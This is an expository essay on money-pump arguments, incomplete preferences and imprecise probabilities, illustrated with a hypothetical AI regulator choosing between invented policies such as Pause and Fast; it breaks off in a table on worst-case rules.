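Governments make AI policy in a series of decisions, and a series of choices can leave an agent with something worse than it started with, even if each choice seems reasonable. Such a series is called a money pump if the agent pays for something it could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) retells the oldest example, from 1955. A professor who has contract A prefers C to A, B to C, and A to B. A dean charges $20 for each exchange, so after three exchanges the professor has contract A again and $60 less.

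The professor's preferences are cyclic. Incomplete preferences need not be, but Gustafsson argues that they also leave an agent open to exploitation, and concludes that rational preferences must be complete. His arguments for transitivity and independence depend on this conclusion because they assume completeness.

### A regulator who reverses course

Suppose a regulator has adopted Pause and is considering Fast. It could return to Pause later, but by then hospitals would rely on new AI systems and would lose them suddenly, so 100 million more people would die than if the regulator had never left Pause. This number, like those for the five policies, is invented.

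| Policy | Loss | Loss at w = 0.1 | Loss at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 3 + 2w | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Fast | 1 + 8w | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Pause after a detour | 3.1 + 2w | 3.3 | 4.1 |

Fast is better than Pause if w is below 1/3, so maximality permits the regulator to switch from Pause to Fast. The soured Pause is better than Fast if w is above 0.35, so maximality also permits the regulator to switch from Fast to the soured Pause. The regulator then has a policy that is worse than the original Pause at every acceptable exchange rate. E-admissibility permits the same two switches, since each is a choice between two options. Interval dominance would permit the soured Pause even if the original were also available, because their ranges of loss overlap.

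A regulator with a single exchange rate would avoid this loss. At w = 0.3 it would move to Fast and stay there, and at w = 0.4 it would never leave Pause. A regulator that accepts both rates can use 0.3 to justify leaving Pause and 0.4 to justify returning.

Planning ahead does not solve the problem by itself. A regulator that compares whole plans will reject leaving Pause and returning, because keeping Pause is better at every rate. It may then choose to move to Fast and stay there. But once it has given up Pause, only Fast and the soured Pause remain, and maximality permits it to abandon its plan and take the soured Pause.

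### Forced and unforced losses

A money pump is forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step. The regulator's pump, which Gustafsson traces to Chang and calls the Single-Souring Money Pump, is non-forcing because the regulator could keep Pause, or move to Fast and stay there, without acting against any preference. Gustafsson concedes that this makes the pump a poor way to exploit anyone, since the exploiter may only swap one policy for the other.

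Still, a regulator that leaves and returns has done something wrong, and Gustafsson asks which of its choices was the mistake. He argues that it was the decision to leave:

1. Leaving Pause and then choosing the soured Pause is irrational as a sequence, because the regulator knew all the options and could have kept Pause.
2. If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
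3. Returning is not irrational. The original Pause is no longer available, and the regulator does not prefer Fast to the soured version.
4. So leaving is irrational if the regulator goes on to return.
5. Whether a choice is rational cannot depend on what the agent will in fact do later. So leaving is irrational even if the regulator would have stayed with Fast.

The general principle, Minimal Unidimensional Precaution, applies to an agent that knows its whole decision problem and can either take X now or move on to a choice between Y and a worse version of X. If the agent does not prefer Y to the worse version of X, it must take X now.

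This principle protects the regulator from the Single-Souring Money Pump, but it also has the odd effect of favouring whichever of two incomparable policies is already in force, provided that no further choice would follow from keeping it. For example, if Fast is in place and a regulator that left it could return only to a soured Fast, the principle implies that the regulator must keep Fast.

Precaution also does not help if both first steps lead to a further choice. Suppose one route leads to a choice between Fast and a soured Pause, and the other to a choice between Pause and a soured Fast. On either route, the regulator may end up with a soured version of a policy that was available intact on the other route. Gustafsson calls this the Dual-Souring Money Pump, and it is also non-forcing.

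### The Precaution Money Pump

Gustafsson's main argument uses a money pump that forces a cautious agent to lose. For the regulator, the pump requires three soured policies: Pause with 0.1 billion extra deaths, Pause with 0.2 billion extra deaths, and Fast with 0.1 billion extra deaths. None of these changes lets the regulator rank Pause against Fast. Fast is better than Pause with 0.2 billion extra deaths only if w is below about 0.37, and Fast with 0.1 billion extra deaths is better than Pause only if w is below about 0.32.

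The regulator starts with Pause and knows that it will receive up to four offers in a fixed order. Accepting an offer ends the series, and turning down all four leaves the regulator with the original Pause.

| Node | Offer | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pause with 0.1 billion extra deaths | 3.1 + 2w |
| 2 | Pause with 0.2 billion extra deaths | 3.2 + 2w |
| 3 | Fast | 1 + 8w |
| 4 | Fast with 0.1 billion extra deaths | 1.1 + 8w |

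The regulator uses backward induction, which means that it predicts its later choices and takes them into account when making earlier ones.

- At node 4, it would choose between the soured Fast and Pause. Neither is better, so it might choose either.
- At node 3, it can accept Fast or go on and end up with the soured Fast or Pause. Going on might bring something worse than Fast and cannot bring anything better, so precaution requires the regulator to accept Fast.
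- At node 2, it can therefore have the twice-soured Pause or Fast. Neither is better, so it might choose either.
- At node 1, it can accept the soured Pause or go on and end up with the twice-soured Pause or Fast. Going on might bring something worse than the soured Pause and cannot bring anything better, so precaution requires the regulator to accept.

The regulator accepts the first offer, and 100 million people die who would have lived if it had refused every offer. Gustafsson notes that a longer series of such offers can make the loss much larger. For these two policies, it could approach one billion deaths. Beyond that point, Fast is at least as good as the soured Pause at every acceptable rate, so the regulator can rank the two.

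A regulator that never looked ahead would avoid the money pump, because it would compare the first offer with the Pause it already has and refuse. The cautious regulator pays because it does not trust itself to refuse the later offers.

### The premises

The argument needs several principles besides the regulator's preferences.

| Premise | Content |
|---|---|
| Weak insensitivity to souring | If there is a gap between two options, a slight souring of at least one of them leaves the gap open. |
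| Symmetry of souring sensitivity | If a slight souring of one option leaves the gap open, so does some slight souring of the other. |
| Unexploitability | An agent that knows its decision problem does not pay for what it could keep by refusing every offer. |
| Preferential invulnerability | If preferences force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in one possible situation, they are irrational in all situations. |
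| Possibility | An agent could face the Precaution Money Pump. |
| Backward induction | An agent predicts its later choices, at least at nodes it can reach without acting irrationally. |
| Decision-tree separability | The rationality of a choice depends only on what can still be reached from it. |
| Irrationality of single sourings | Passing up X and then choosing a soured X is irrational as a sequence. |
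| Rational decomposition | If the agent's beliefs and preferences are not irrational, an irrational sequence contains an irrational choice. |
| Future-choice independence | The rationality of a choice does not depend on what the agent later chooses. |

Separability and the last three premises together imply Minimal Unidimensional Precaution. Someone who finds that principle obvious can assume it and drop the last three premises, but the argument still needs separability.

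The two premises about souring are well supported. Gustafsson treats weak insensitivity as part of what distinguishes a gap from indifference. He defends symmetry by saying that whatever makes two options hard to compare should affect both alike. Symmetry follows directly when preferences come from a valuation set, because a gap between Fast and Pause exists only if Fast is better by some margin at one acceptable rate and Pause is better by some margin at another. Either policy can therefore lose part of its margin without closing the gap. A policy always has a slightly worse version, such as one with a few more deaths, whereas an outcome in which a person never exists may have no slightly worse version for that person.

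Backward induction is more contentious, because it can require an agent to trust its own rationality at a node it could reach only by acting irrationally. Gustafsson avoids this with a proof by contradiction. Suppose the regulator could reach all four nodes without acting irrationally. It would then reason as above and conclude that turning down Fast at node 3 is irrational, so it could not rationally reach node 4 after all. Similar reasoning rules out node 3 and then node 2, so the regulator must accept the first offer.

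A regulator is unlikely to face these four offers, but Gustafsson's argument requires only that they be possible. He thinks that preferences are defective in every case if they force an agent to act irrationally in any possible case. Critics reply that strange enough cases can cause trouble for any preferences. For example, if an agent with ordinary preferences faces an endless series of offers, each adding more money than the last, with a penalty for accepting them all, the agent must stop somewhere and forgo a sure gain. Gustafsson answers that forgoing a gain is different from paying for what one already has, and that ordinary preferences never force anyone to do the latter. This distinction is fair for a trader but less so for a regulator, because 100 million deaths are equally bad whether the regulator causes them or fails to prevent them.

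### Whether some single choice must be the mistake

Rabinowicz rejects rational decomposition. In Gustafsson's account of his example, an agent is undecided between two complete rankings. One supports giving up the original option, and the other supports taking back a soured version of it. Each choice is defensible on its own, but the sequence is irrational. The regulator's case has the same structure, with exchange rates of 0.3 and 0.4 in place of the two rankings.

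Gustafsson replies that agents can only act at particular moments. If no choice in the sequence is irrational when the agent makes it, then the irrationality of the whole sequence never gives the agent a reason to act differently. But a requirement on sequences can guide an agent that remembers its earlier choices. When the regulator considers returning, it can see that this would complete a sequence it has reason to avoid. Gustafsson would say that this makes returning irrational, which is consistent with decomposition but violates separability. The dispute is therefore about whether the regulator's past choices can bear on what it should do now.

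The answer also depends on what gaps are. Suppose Broome is right that they are due to vagueness. If w is below 1/3, returning was a mistake. If w is above 0.35, leaving was a mistake. If w is between those rates, both were. So the regulator definitely made a mistake, although neither choice was definitely a mistake. Step 3 of Gustafsson's argument then fails, because returning is not definitely worse but is not definitely acceptable either. Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, argues that the distinction between incompleteness and indeterminacy also matters for transitivity, because the standard money-pump argument for transitivity fails if preferences may be incomplete but works if they must be complete and may be indeterminate.

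With hard gaps, neither move gives the regulator a worse policy than the one it had just before, but the two moves together leave it with a worse policy than it started with. The Precaution Money Pump is therefore most threatening to people who believe in hard gaps.

Future-choice independence can also be disputed. In a footnote to his 2016 paper, Gustafsson himself held that leaving is irrational if the agent later takes the soured option, but permissible if it does not. He now rejects this view because it makes whether a regulator acts rationally in leaving Pause depend on something that has not happened yet. That objection seems right, but the regulator can still consider what it expects to do. If it is certain that it would stay with Fast, it is hard to see what it needs to guard against.

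### Refusing what is worse than an option passed up

The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects the claim that an agent must have complete preferences or suffer avoidable losses. AI safety researchers have often attributed this claim to theorems in decision theory. Thornley points out that the best-known theorem, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, is only that an agent maximizes expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, including completeness. It is not about avoidable losses. Another theorem is, but it assumes completeness from the start. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that incomplete preferences lead to such losses, but they rely on premises that an agent can reject.

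Thornley proposes that an agent never choose an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. A regulator that has given up Pause for Fast may not take the soured Pause, so it stays with Fast. In the Precaution Money Pump, the rule changes the predictions as follows:

- At node 4, the regulator has turned down Fast, so it may not accept the soured Fast. It keeps Pause.
- At node 3, it chooses between Fast and Pause and may take either.
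- At node 2, it has turned down the soured Pause, so it may not accept the twice-soured one. It goes on.
- At node 1, going on leads to Fast or Pause. Neither is worse than the soured Pause, and Pause is better, so the regulator turns down the offer.

Precaution no longer traps the regulator, because the regulator can rely on its later choices.

Thornley also proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that these are transitive and that the agent knows what choices it will face and uses backward induction. Such an agent would not move to a node where every option is worse than one it passed up. Suppose the rule forbids B, because B is worse than a rejected option A, and leaves only C. If C were worse than B, it would also be worse than A, so every option at the node would be worse than A and the agent would not have moved there. The rule therefore decides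 only between options that the agent's preferences leave open.

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) develops a similar idea formally. Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no money pump can force it to lose, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when nothing forces it to.

Petersen builds on the work of the philosopher Richard Bradley, who argues in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015) that rational preferences need not be complete or transitive. They need only avoid cycles in which each option is at least as good as the next and at least one is strictly better than the next. His choice rule, strong maximality, eliminates every option that is worse than another and then every option that is exactly as good as an eliminated one.

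Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this test to whole plans. If several plans pass, the agent must pick one that was not worse than another of them at an earlier stage. The regulator's plan to return to Pause fails because keeping Pause was better. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule is opportunistic under certainty. The result also holds under uncertainty for an agent that looks ahead and reconsiders its plans, so long as the probability of an event does not depend on what the agent plans to do after it. For an agent that uses a suitable form of backward induction, the result holds without that condition. The proofs assume a single probability function, so they do not cover credal sets, which cause further problems in sequences of choices.

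Opportunism matters for gains as well as losses. Suppose that trying Fast for a year would teach inspectors how to run Pause with 0.1 billion fewer deaths. A regulator that rejects any change that is worse under even one acceptable exchange rate will never leave Pause, so it will never get the improved version. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell argued that gaps in preferences lead agents into such losses. Thornley replies that they considered only this kind of veto, applied one step at a time. Dynamic Strong Maximality would let the regulator aim for Fast or the improved Pause, but not keep the original Pause.

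These results show that an agent with incomplete preferences is not forced to lose. They do not refute Gustafsson's argument, which is about what rationality permits, because both rules violate separability by making the regulator's choice depend on options it can no longer reach.

### Sunk costs and resolute choice

Separability means only that a lost option is not itself a reason for or against anything. An agent that satisfies it can still remember everything and use past events as evidence about what its present options will bring. The forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* therefore overstates the assumption when it objects that separability describes agents without memory.

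Gustafsson defends it by appealing to sunk costs. By the time the regulator considers returning, it can no longer get the original Pause. It has to choose between Fast and the soured Pause, and it prefers neither to the other. If it refuses the soured Pause because it once could have had the original, it lets a loss it can no longer avoid affect its decision.

The economist Mark Machina gives an example in which the past does seem to matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child outright. If the coin selects Abigail, the mother then prefers to give Abigail the treat, a preference she would not have had without the toss. Gustafsson replies that fairness is part of the outcome, so Abigail getting the treat fairly differs from Abigail getting it unfairly. He denies that the regulator can say the same about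 a soured Pause it could have avoided, because he thinks it is irrational to care about lost options for their own sake.

This is more convincing for a private trader than for a government, because citizens judge governments partly by whether deaths were avoidable. The families of the 100 million could complain that the government gave up a better version of the same policy. But that complaint does not show that the regulator should stay with Fast, under which other people may lose much more.

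Resolute choice is the philosopher Edward McClennen's idea that an agent should carry out a plan even if it would choose differently without it. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions and rejects them all.

| What the agent does | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|
| Follows the plan while preferring to deviate | Acting against one's overall preference is irrational. |
| Changes its preferences to fit the plan | If it must give up its old preferences to avoid loss, they were irrational. |
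| Makes itself unable to deviate | Adopting a plan does not remove this ability, and tying one's hands is a further option that may have its own cost. |
| Has a second-order preference for being steadfast | This preference already belongs among its ordinary preferences. |
| Counts breaking the plan, or being pumped, as part of the outcome | It is irrational to care about these things for their own sake. |
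| Follows the plan unless it prefers to deviate | Nothing is irrational about deviating either. |

Most of these objections concern agents who are tempted to break their plans. A regulator with a gap is not, because it does not prefer the soured Pause to Fast. It needs only the last version, which Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach and which is close to the rules of Thornley and Petersen. Gustafsson objects that the regulator planned to stay with Fast because the original Pause was better than the soured one, and that this reason no longer applies once the original is gone.

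Gustafsson is probably right that the regulator has no reason to stay with Fast if it considers only what it can still achieve. But it has no reason to leave either, so it loses nothing by following the rule, and an agent that always follows the rule never suffers an avoidable loss. People ignore sunk costs to avoid wasting more resources, and the regulator wastes nothing by staying. Gustafsson would insist that this does not make deviating irrational. A defender of gaps can grant that and still hold that a regulator may adopt the rule, expect to follow it, and plan accordingly.

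### Whether memory completes the preferences

If the regulator remembers everything it has turned down, it may come to behave as if it had complete preferences. In a comment on Petersen's article, one critic objects that the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on acts like an agent with a complete ranking that favours that plan. Its preferences would then be incomplete only for the instant before it picks the plan.

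Petersen compares this agent with a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict that it will end up there. This does not mean that the mule prefers hay, since it could just as well have gone for the water.

The five policies also show a difference in behaviour. Suppose a regulator has turned down both Pause and Fast at different times, perhaps by switching from Pause to Fast and later to an improved Pause. It must now refuse every soured version of either policy. But if it can choose between an improved Pause and an equally improved Fast, it may take either, because its memory sets a minimum standard for each kind of policy without ranking one kind against the other.

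Following Dynamic Strong Maximality also differs from choosing an exchange rate at random and sticking to it. A regulator that stuck to one exchange rate would never choose Staged over Fast and Pause, but Dynamic Strong Maximality, like ordinary maximality, permits that choice.

Petersen calls the gradual loss of permissible options through repeated choice "trammelling", and argues that it does not occur if the agent knows the structure of its decision problem. If the agent is unaware that further choices will follow, trammelling can occur, but only when new options appear, and Petersen proves a limit on it. The proof sorts options into classes so that two options are comparable if and only if they are in the same class. The agent can always choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are classes. The five policies form three classes: Race and Fast, Staged alone, and Pause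 and Ban. The best in each class are Fast, Staged and Pause, which are the policies that maximality permits.

This limit depends on the classes being separate, and large sourings can connect them. A version of Pause with 1.2 billion extra deaths is worse than both Pause and Fast at every acceptable rate, so it is comparable with both, although they are not comparable with each other. The proof does not apply to a menu that includes this version, and it also leaves out chance events. It therefore undermines the claim that memory must eventually close a real regulator's gaps, but it does not establish that those gaps would last indefinitely.

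Completing the preferences would still be simpler, because a regulator that adopted w = 0.3 and never changed it would need no record of the past. But the regulator would have no good reason for picking 0.3, and completeness alone would not guarantee protection from exploitation. Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, argue that agents with complete preferences can also be exploited if they care about how ambiguous their evidence is. Gustafsson does not ask people to rank every pair of options in advance. He thinks of a preference as a disposition to rank two options if one were to compare them, much as a calculator can add numbers without storing every sum. But he understands a gap as a pair that remains unranked after the comparison, so more deliberation need not remove it.

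### Governments that change hands

McClennen thought of resolute choice as cooperation between a person's present and future selves. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) describes its psychological feasibility as a fundamental problem, since a later self may see no reason to cooperate. A government has some advantages over a person because it can keep written records of which policies it rejected and what it expected them to cost, and can require officials to check proposed changes against those records. New ministers may still wonder why options their predecessors gave up should limit them, and separability gives them an argument for ignoring the records.

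Elections cause a different problem, because a new government may have different values. Suppose the old government used w = 0.3 and the new one uses w = 0.4. The old government replaces Pause with Fast, which cuts the loss from 3.6 to 3.4 by its standard. The new one then replaces Fast with the soured Pause, which cuts the loss from 4.2 to 3.9 by its standard. Both governments have complete preferences, but the country ends up with a policy that both consider worse than the original Pause. Money-pump arguments assume fixed preferences, so this loss is not evidence against gaps, and requiring every government to have complete preferences would not prevent it.

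The old government can partly protect itself by looking ahead. At w = 0.3, the soured Pause has a loss of 3.7. If the next government will reverse course with probability q, moving to Fast has an expected loss of 3.4 + 0.3q, compared with 3.6 for keeping Pause, so the move is worthwhile only if q is below two-thirds.

The old government could also pass a law against reversal, but that would be a further option with its own drawbacks. The most serious is that the law might prevent a later government from responding to evidence. Suppose a year of Fast would reveal whether its true risk is 5 or 11 percentage points, each equally likely, while the risk of Pause stays at 2. If a government plans to keep Fast if the risk is 5 and return to the soured Pause if it is 11, its expected loss is half of 1 + 5w plus half of 3.1 + 2w, or 2.05 + 3.5w. At every acceptable rate, this is lower than the loss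 from keeping Pause. Thornley's rule therefore has to compare whole plans when evidence may arrive, as Petersen's does. A law that forbade any return to a worse version of an earlier policy would rule out this plan.

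## Sequences of choices under imprecise probabilities

An agent with definite values can still do badly over a series of choices if her probabilities are imprecise. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, gives an example. An agent who cares only about money has very little evidence about some proposition H, such as that it will rain tomorrow, and her probability for H is the whole range from 0.1 to 0.8. She knows that she will be offered two bets, one right after the other, and that she will learn nothing about H in between.

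- Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false.
- Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false.

If p is the probability of H, Bet A has an expected value of 15 − 25p dollars, which ranges from −$5 to $12.50. Bet B has an expected value of 25p − 10 dollars, which ranges from −$7.50 to $10. Each bet is better than nothing on some acceptable probabilities and worse on others, so maximality permits her to refuse A and then to refuse B. But accepting both would have gained her $5 whether or not H is true. Elga finds it absurd that a perfectly rational agent might refuse both, and concludes that such an agent must have precise probabilities.

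### The same bets on one menu

Suppose the agent must answer both offers at once.

| Option | Expected value | Best option if |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both | 0 | Never |
| Accept only A | 15 − 25p | p is below 0.4 |
| Accept only B | 25p − 10 | p is above 0.6 |
| Accept both | 5 | p is between 0.4 and 0.6 |

Accepting both bets is better than refusing both at every probability, so maximality rules out refusing both and permits the other options. E-admissibility and interval dominance give the same result. The agent misses the $5 only if she treats Bet B as a separate choice between accepting B and refusing it. Refusing A makes sense only if p is at least 0.6, and refusing B only if p is at most 0.4, so no single probability supports both refusals.

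Governments often divide decisions in this way. In a hypothetical example, two ministries accept the same range, 0.1 to 0.8, for the probability that AI progress will be rapid. One could fund a programme that saves 15 million lives if progress is slow but loses 10 million if progress is rapid, because it draws money from elsewhere. The other could fund a programme with these two outcomes swapped. Each ministry may reject its own programme, but if both do, they forgo a certain gain of five million lives.

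Elga considers several ways to rule out refusing both bets without giving up imprecise probabilities. The agent could evaluate every bet using the midpoint of her range, 0.45. But she would then have to value at exactly $45 a ticket that pays $100 if H is true, and it would be strange for her evidence to determine an exact price when it does not determine an exact probability. Alternatively, refusing A could narrow her range to between 0.6 and 0.8, which would lead her to accept B. But refusing a bet gives her no evidence about H, just as putting on a raincoat gives no evidence that it will rain.

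She could also plan to accept B if she refuses A. Elga objects that someone considering B faces the same consequences whether she refused A or was never offered it. This objection again appeals to separability, and as with gaps in value, the reply is that keeping to the plan never requires her to act against her preferences. Mogensen accepts that anyone who calls refusing both offers irrational must deny that a sequence of rational acts is always rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* also reports a reply from Seamus Bradley and Katie Steele, who say that if Elga's argument worked, a parallel argument would show that no goods are incommensurable. They think this is a reason to reject Elga's argument, though Gustafsson might welcome the conclusion.

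### Evidence that widens a range

Γ-maximin, a rule for imprecise probabilities that picks the option with the highest worst-case expected value, does lead the agent to accept both bets. If she has accepted A, she will accept B, because this raises her worst-case expected value from −$5 to $5. If she has refused A, she will also refuse B, which has a worst-case expected value of −$7.50. Looking ahead, she therefore compares $5 with nothing and accepts both. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that the rule escapes his criticism, but notes that it sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information, a result he credits to the statistician and philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld.

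An agent who maximizes expected value with precise probabilities never has to do this. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free evidence cannot lower the expected value of such an agent's decision. Once she has the evidence, she can choose the best option for each possible finding, and the expected value of choosing this way is at least as high as that of any single option chosen for all findings.

*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows how the result fails when probabilities are imprecise. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn, then draws a marble from it at random. A bet wins $3 if the marble is black and loses $1 if it is white. The probability of black is exactly one half, so the bet's expected value is $1.

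Suppose the agent first learns which urn the coin selected. That urn might hold any number of black marbles from none to ten, so the probability of black now ranges from 0 to 1, and the bet is worth anything from −$1 to $3. The same happens whichever urn was selected. This widening of a probability range in response to evidence is called dilation. *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference* (Wasserman and Seidenfeld, 1994) describes it as a uniform loss of precision.

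It seems odd that an agent should become less certain about the marble whatever she learns, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this easier to understand by comparing her to a group of people with different precise opinions. Everyone starts with a probability of one half for black. When they hear that the coin selected the first urn, those who think it holds mostly black marbles raise their estimates and the others lower theirs. The group now disagrees, although no one has reasoned badly.

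Dilation can cost an agent money if she follows Γ-maximin. After learning which urn it is, she would refuse the bet because its worst case is a loss of $1. If she does not learn this, she takes the bet and expects to gain $1. She will therefore pay any fee below $1 to avoid learning it.

The amounts can be much larger in public policy. If the exchange rate is w = 0.3, Pause has a loss of 3.6 billion deaths. Suppose, as in the example of a government that tries Fast for a year, that the true risk of Fast is equally likely to be 5 or 11 percentage points. Its loss is then 2.5 or 4.3 billion, with an average of 3.4 billion. A free test would show which of two equally likely internal structures the new AI systems have. One structure goes with the high risk and the other with the low risk, but nobody has evidence about which is which.

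Whatever the test finds, the probability of the high risk widens from one half to the interval [0, 1]. The worst case for Fast becomes 4.3 billion, so under Γ-maximin the government would choose Pause. If it foresees this, it will accept up to 200 million extra deaths to prevent the test.

Bradley and Steele prove that maximality never requires an agent to pay to avoid evidence, though it may permit her to. According to each probability function in her set, the evidence would be worth having if that function alone determined her later decision. But that decision depends on the whole set, so she cannot be sure how she will use the evidence. Paying to avoid it is therefore less foolish than it looks, because it protects her from a later choice that she now considers a mistake. This explains the behaviour but gives little reason to adopt a rule that requires it.

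Economists have had a similar argument about whether ambiguity aversion, a preference for bets with known odds over bets with unknown odds, is rational. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) call it ubiquitous, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that treating it as rational leads to aversion to information and sensitivity to irrelevant sunk costs, which they say most economists would consider absurd or irrational.

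### Paying not to know

Elga and Gustafsson extend the argument to a very wide class of ambiguity-averse agents with complete preferences. One of their examples uses two urns of red and black balls. Half the balls in the first urn are red, and nobody knows the proportion in the second. Someone will draw a ball from each. The agent would rather bet on the first urn than on the second, whether the bet is on red or on black. In their proof, they consider what happens if she learns whether the two balls have the same colour.

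1. If the colours match, a bet on red pays the same at either urn, so she no longer prefers the known urn. The same is true of black.
2. If the colours differ, she may no longer prefer the known urn for a bet on red. In that case, she loses her original preference about red whatever she learns.
3. Otherwise, she still prefers red from the known urn to red from the unknown urn. But when the colours differ, red from the known urn pays exactly when black from the unknown urn does, and red from the unknown urn pays exactly when black from the known urn does. She must therefore prefer black from the unknown urn, so she loses her original preference about black whatever she learns.

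Suppose she would lose her preference about red. She holds a bet on red from the known urn, with a $1 charge attached. She can either pay another $1 to hear nothing, or hear whether the colours match and then choose between her bet and a free bet on red from the unknown urn. She foresees that she would switch to the unknown urn, because even if she were indifferent between the urns, switching would save her the $1 charge. If her present preference for the known urn is worth more than $2 to her, she pays the extra dollar, although she could have kept her bet by declining both the payment and the switch.

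This proof assumes less than earlier ones. Its main assumption about learning is that once an agent has ruled out a possibility, what a bet would have paid in that case no longer matters. The proof uses only the limited backward induction of the Precaution Money Pump, and Elga and Gustafsson give a variant that exploits agents who do not look ahead at all.

The argument assumes that the agent can always rank her options, so it applies to Γ-maximin but not to maximality or E-admissibility. Elga and Gustafsson also acknowledge that inferring irrationality from exploitability requires answering many objections and proving that suitable preferences without ambiguity aversion are safe from exploitation.

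### Solving a decision tree backwards

A decision tree shows an agent's choices and the events that may happen between them. People usually solve a tree by backward induction, which means starting at the last choices, discarding the options their decision rule forbids, and working back to the first. For an agent that maximizes expected value with one probability function, this gives the same result as comparing every complete plan at the outset. Kikuti and colleagues examined whether this also holds for six decision rules when probabilities are imprecise.

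| Rule | Does solving backwards always match comparing whole plans? |
|---|---|
| Γ-maximin | No |
| Γ-maximax (picks the highest best case) | No |
| Γ-maximix (picks the highest weighted average of worst and best cases) | No |
| Interval dominance | No |
| Maximality | Yes |
| E-admissibility | Yes |

They believed that nobody had previously noticed the failure of interval dominance. In a version of their example with a $100 prize, an event has a probability between 10% and 30%. If it happens, the agent chooses between a ticket with a 60% to 80% chance of winning and one with a 20% to 40% chance. If it does not happen, she gets a ticket with a 40% to 60% chance.

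At the later choice, the better ticket is worth at least $60 and the worse one at most $40, so interval dominance forbids the worse one. But the whole plan of choosing the better ticket is worth $42 to $66, and the whole plan of choosing the worse one is worth $34 to $58. These ranges overlap, mainly because both plans share the uncertain third ticket, so interval dominance permits the plan with the worse ticket. Maximality still forbids that plan, as it forbade Race, because the worse ticket lowers the plan's value by at least $2 on every acceptable probability.

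Comparing whole plans is therefore not enough if the rule is poor. It also takes a lot of work. If a regulator runs three annual tests, each with two possible results, and grants or refuses a licence after every test, there are 16,384 plans to compare. Under maximality or E-admissibility, the regulator can work backwards through the decision tree and discard bad partial plans along the way without changing the final answer. But this method only identifies the acceptable plans. In Elga's example, it rules out refusing both bets, and the agent still has to carry out one of the remaining plans.

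### Schedules of licences and tests

A regulator can apply this by deciding in advance what it will do after each test result and judging the whole plan. *Partially Ordered Preferences in Decision Trees* (Kikuti, Cozman and de Campos, 2005) gives a simple example in which drilling for oil costs $70,000 and a seismic test costs $10,000. Drilling without the test has an expected profit of $20,000 to $32,000. Testing first, and drilling unless the result is bad, has an expected profit of about $25,500 to $42,600. Γ-maximin selects the second plan because its minimum expected profit is higher, so the rule does not always discourage testing.

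There are four schedules for the test of the AI systems' internal structure. Let q be the probability that the first structure is the dangerous one. Any value of q from 0 to 1 is acceptable.

| Schedule | Expected loss (billions of deaths) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Fast whatever the test finds | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Pause whatever the test finds | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Fast for the first structure, Pause for the second | 3.05 + 0.9q | 3.05 to 3.95 |
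| Pause for the first structure, Fast for the second | 3.95 − 0.9q | 3.05 to 3.95 |

Maximality forbids the schedule that always leads to Pause, because always choosing Fast leads to 200 million fewer deaths at every value of q. But it permits a regulator that waits for the test result to choose Pause after either result. Nobody would notice afterwards that the regulator would have chosen Pause either way, because the test produces only one result. A written schedule would show this. It would also remove the reason for avoiding the test, since the regulator could run the test and still choose Fast without any added loss, if it follows the schedule.

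All this depends on the agent knowing which choices lie ahead. Elga stipulates that she hears about both bets in advance. If Bet B comes as a surprise, she made no mistake in refusing A, because she did not know she could take both. Even the plan-keeping proposal that Elga criticises binds an agent only if nothing unforeseen happens. An AI regulator will often be surprised, for example by a new kind of system or a test invented after it wrote the schedule.

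This also limits the force of Elga's argument against DiGiovanni's claim that people are too unaware of their options' consequences to prefer one to another on impartial grounds. A 2026 forum post, also called *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, dismisses that claim for relying on imprecise probabilities. But unlike an unaware agent, Elga's agent knows exactly which bets are coming and what each one pays. Elga also allows that the same evidence may permit several precise probability functions, so a government that accepted his conclusion might still not know which one to use.

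When an unexpected choice arises, a regulator can at least check whether some acceptable probability supports the new decision together with the earlier ones. The agent who has refused A would find that no acceptable probability supports refusing both A and B, and could accept B. The check is useful only if the credal set is the same as before. If a new kind of system makes the old probabilities untenable, the earlier decisions are a poor guide, and the regulator needs a new schedule. A law that sets a schedule of licences and tests should therefore state which discoveries would require a new one.

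## Worst-case rules and the precautionary principle

A regulator that judges whole plans by maximality may still have several left, as with the five AI policies, where maximality permits Fast, Staged and Pause. Many people think the government should then take the most cautious course if one of the dangers is a catastrophe. Decision theorists have turned this idea into worst-case rules, and diplomats have turned it into the precautionary principle.

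### Worst case, best case and regret

As before, V_s(a) is the expected value of option a under standard s.

- Γ-maximin picks the option whose lowest V_s(a) is highest.
- Γ-maximax picks the option whose highest V_s(a) is highest.
- Minimax regret picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. The regret of a under s is the highest expected value available under s minus V_s(a).

The table applies these rules to the five policies, whose numbers are invented. Losses and regrets are in billions of deaths.

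| Policy | Highest loss | Lowest loss | Regret at w = 0.1 | Regret at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 5.45 | 1.85 | 0.05 | 1.45 |
| Fast | 5.00 | 1.80 | 0 | 1.00 |
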